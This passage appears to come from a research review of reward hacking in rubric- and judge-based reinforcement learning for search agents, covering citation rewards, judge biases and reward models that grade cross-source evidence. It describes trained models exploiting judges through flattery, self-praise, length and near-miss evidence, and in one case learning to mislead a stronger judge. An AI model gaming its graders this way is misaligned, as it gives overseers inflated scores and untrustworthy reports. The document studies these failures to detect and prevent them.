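An agent can also make claims that are easier to support. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found something similar when it rewarded a model for the share of its statements that were true. The share rose by 24.7 points, but the model's answers beat the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding a reward for detail lowered this win rate to 36.9%, because the model added true but general statements that were less relevant to the question. Combining the reward for truth with one for relevance raised the win rate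 to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

That study checked facts rather than citations, so it is an inference that an agent rewarded for citations could similarly fill a report about the Korlund Bridge with well-sourced sentences about Norway. Zhang and colleagues limit the risk by fixing the requirements before training. Even so, when they removed the connection check, their agent learned to find names that fitted isolated requirements but were unconnected to its answer.

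The third possibility is that the system learns what its particular judge will accept. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and scientific questions, with a list of criteria for each. One model judged the answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models checked them separately. The team measured how often the training judge's new approvals were wrong:

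Wrong credit = (newly approved criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (all newly approved criteria)

With the weak judge GPT-4o-mini, wrong credit rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, wrong credit stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

Across all runs, about a third of the errors came from accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion, and 21% from accepting an answer that was merely on the right topic. Judges make similar mistakes with near-miss evidence, so a citation reward probably has the same weakness, although this experiment did not test one.

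Models learn to exploit some of a judge's weaknesses sooner than others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, flattery and excessive length among the known ways of exploiting judges.

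Some evidence scores barely check the evidence. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to decide whether a source supports a claim and to quote the matching parts of both. The score for the quotations depends only on whether they are present, have a valid label and are of a reasonable length, so a quotation that appears nowhere in the source could get full marks. During training, this score rose from 0.917 to 0.997, while the F1 score for the model's verdicts rose only from 64.9 to 69.0 out of 100. The near-perfect score is therefore a poor measure of whether the model chose the right evidence.

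### Reward models that compare sources

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test that separates the presence of a citation from stronger kinds of support. The reward model being tested judges the evidence behind an answer one level at a time and stops at the first failure. The answer gets the number of the level it fails, or 7 if it passes every level that applies.

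The test contains 1,160 examples. The team made most of them by rewriting answers from a real search assistant so that each would fail at a chosen level or pass every level. The table gives the F1 scores of two trained reward models, averaged over the possible verdicts at each level.

| Level | What the answer has to do | Smaller model (4B) | Larger model (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cite an existing page on the topic | 0.863 | 0.583 |
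| 2 | Have support from at least two cited sources | 0.965 | 0.973 |
| 3 | Use sources with independent origins | 0.888 | 0.897 |
| 4 | Notice any conflict between sources | 0.847 | 0.856 |
| 5, no conflict | Claim neither too much nor too little | 0.709 | 0.766 |
| 5, conflict | Attribute the disagreement to particular sources | 0.982 | 0.937 |
| 6 | Weigh conflicting sources by authority, date and consistency | 0.924 | 0.890 |

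A claim that goes far beyond its source passes level 1 if the page is on topic, so level 1 does not test entailment. When the sources agree, overclaiming is checked at level 5, where the smaller model did worst and the larger model second worst. The larger model's low score at level 1 is harder to explain. It may come partly from how the team selected examples, because they had removed 226 failures at the first two levels that nearly every system recognized.

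After training, the smaller model gave exactly the right final level for 83.9% of the examples, up from 38.3%. The best untrained model, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 86.6% but wrote more than six times as much text per judgment, which matters when training requires hundreds of thousands of judgments.

Zhao and colleagues also used the levels to examine 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which an answer checker had passed. In 85 of them, the cited pages did not have independent origins, as when several websites repeat one press release. This standard is stricter than entailment, since an answer with only one source fails at level 2 even if that source is excellent.

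The team then used the smaller reward model to train another model to write answers from fixed search results. The average level rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers at levels 5 to 7 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. But the number of answers that stopped at level 3 also rose, from 123 to 172 out of 512, probably because many answers that had lacked citations now had several from the same origin. The reward did not include correctness, so the answers used evidence better but were not necessarily more correct.

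### When the same judge trains and grades

If the judge used in training also grades the result, a higher score may mean only that the system has learned to satisfy that judge. The main studies used other models for at least part of their final grading.

| Study | Judge in training | Judges of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5-Chat, comparing answers with known ones |
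| *Dr.Credit* | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two Gemini models on the three outside tests |
| Zhao and colleagues | Their own 4B model | Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the same levels |

Zhang and colleagues report the most convincing gains, because a system cannot raise its score against known answers by adding citations. Zhao and colleagues changed the judge but kept the criteria, so any weakness in the criteria affects both training and the final score. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such weaknesses can matter even with a strong judge. Judges using the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

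Training can also invalidate a correction for judge error. The judge in the earlier example accepts 30% of unsupported claims and reports a support rate of 69% when the true rate is 60%. If the system then learns to write unsupported claims that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the reported rate rises to 81% although the true rate is still 60%. An evaluator who corrected for the original 30% would estimate the true rate at 78%.

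*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this every 20 training steps by grading the same responses with the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. A growing gap between their scores is a warning sign, because a fixed bias in either judge would not make the gap grow. But *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a model trained with reasoning judges also learned to mislead the stronger judge, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

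Human checks are more independent, but they have to cover the trained system. Zhang and colleagues had people review the judge's decisions on ten attempts, and the judge had assessed 95.1% of the 164 requirements correctly. Those attempts came from the model before reinforcement learning, so the review could not show whether the trained agent had learned to exploit the judge.
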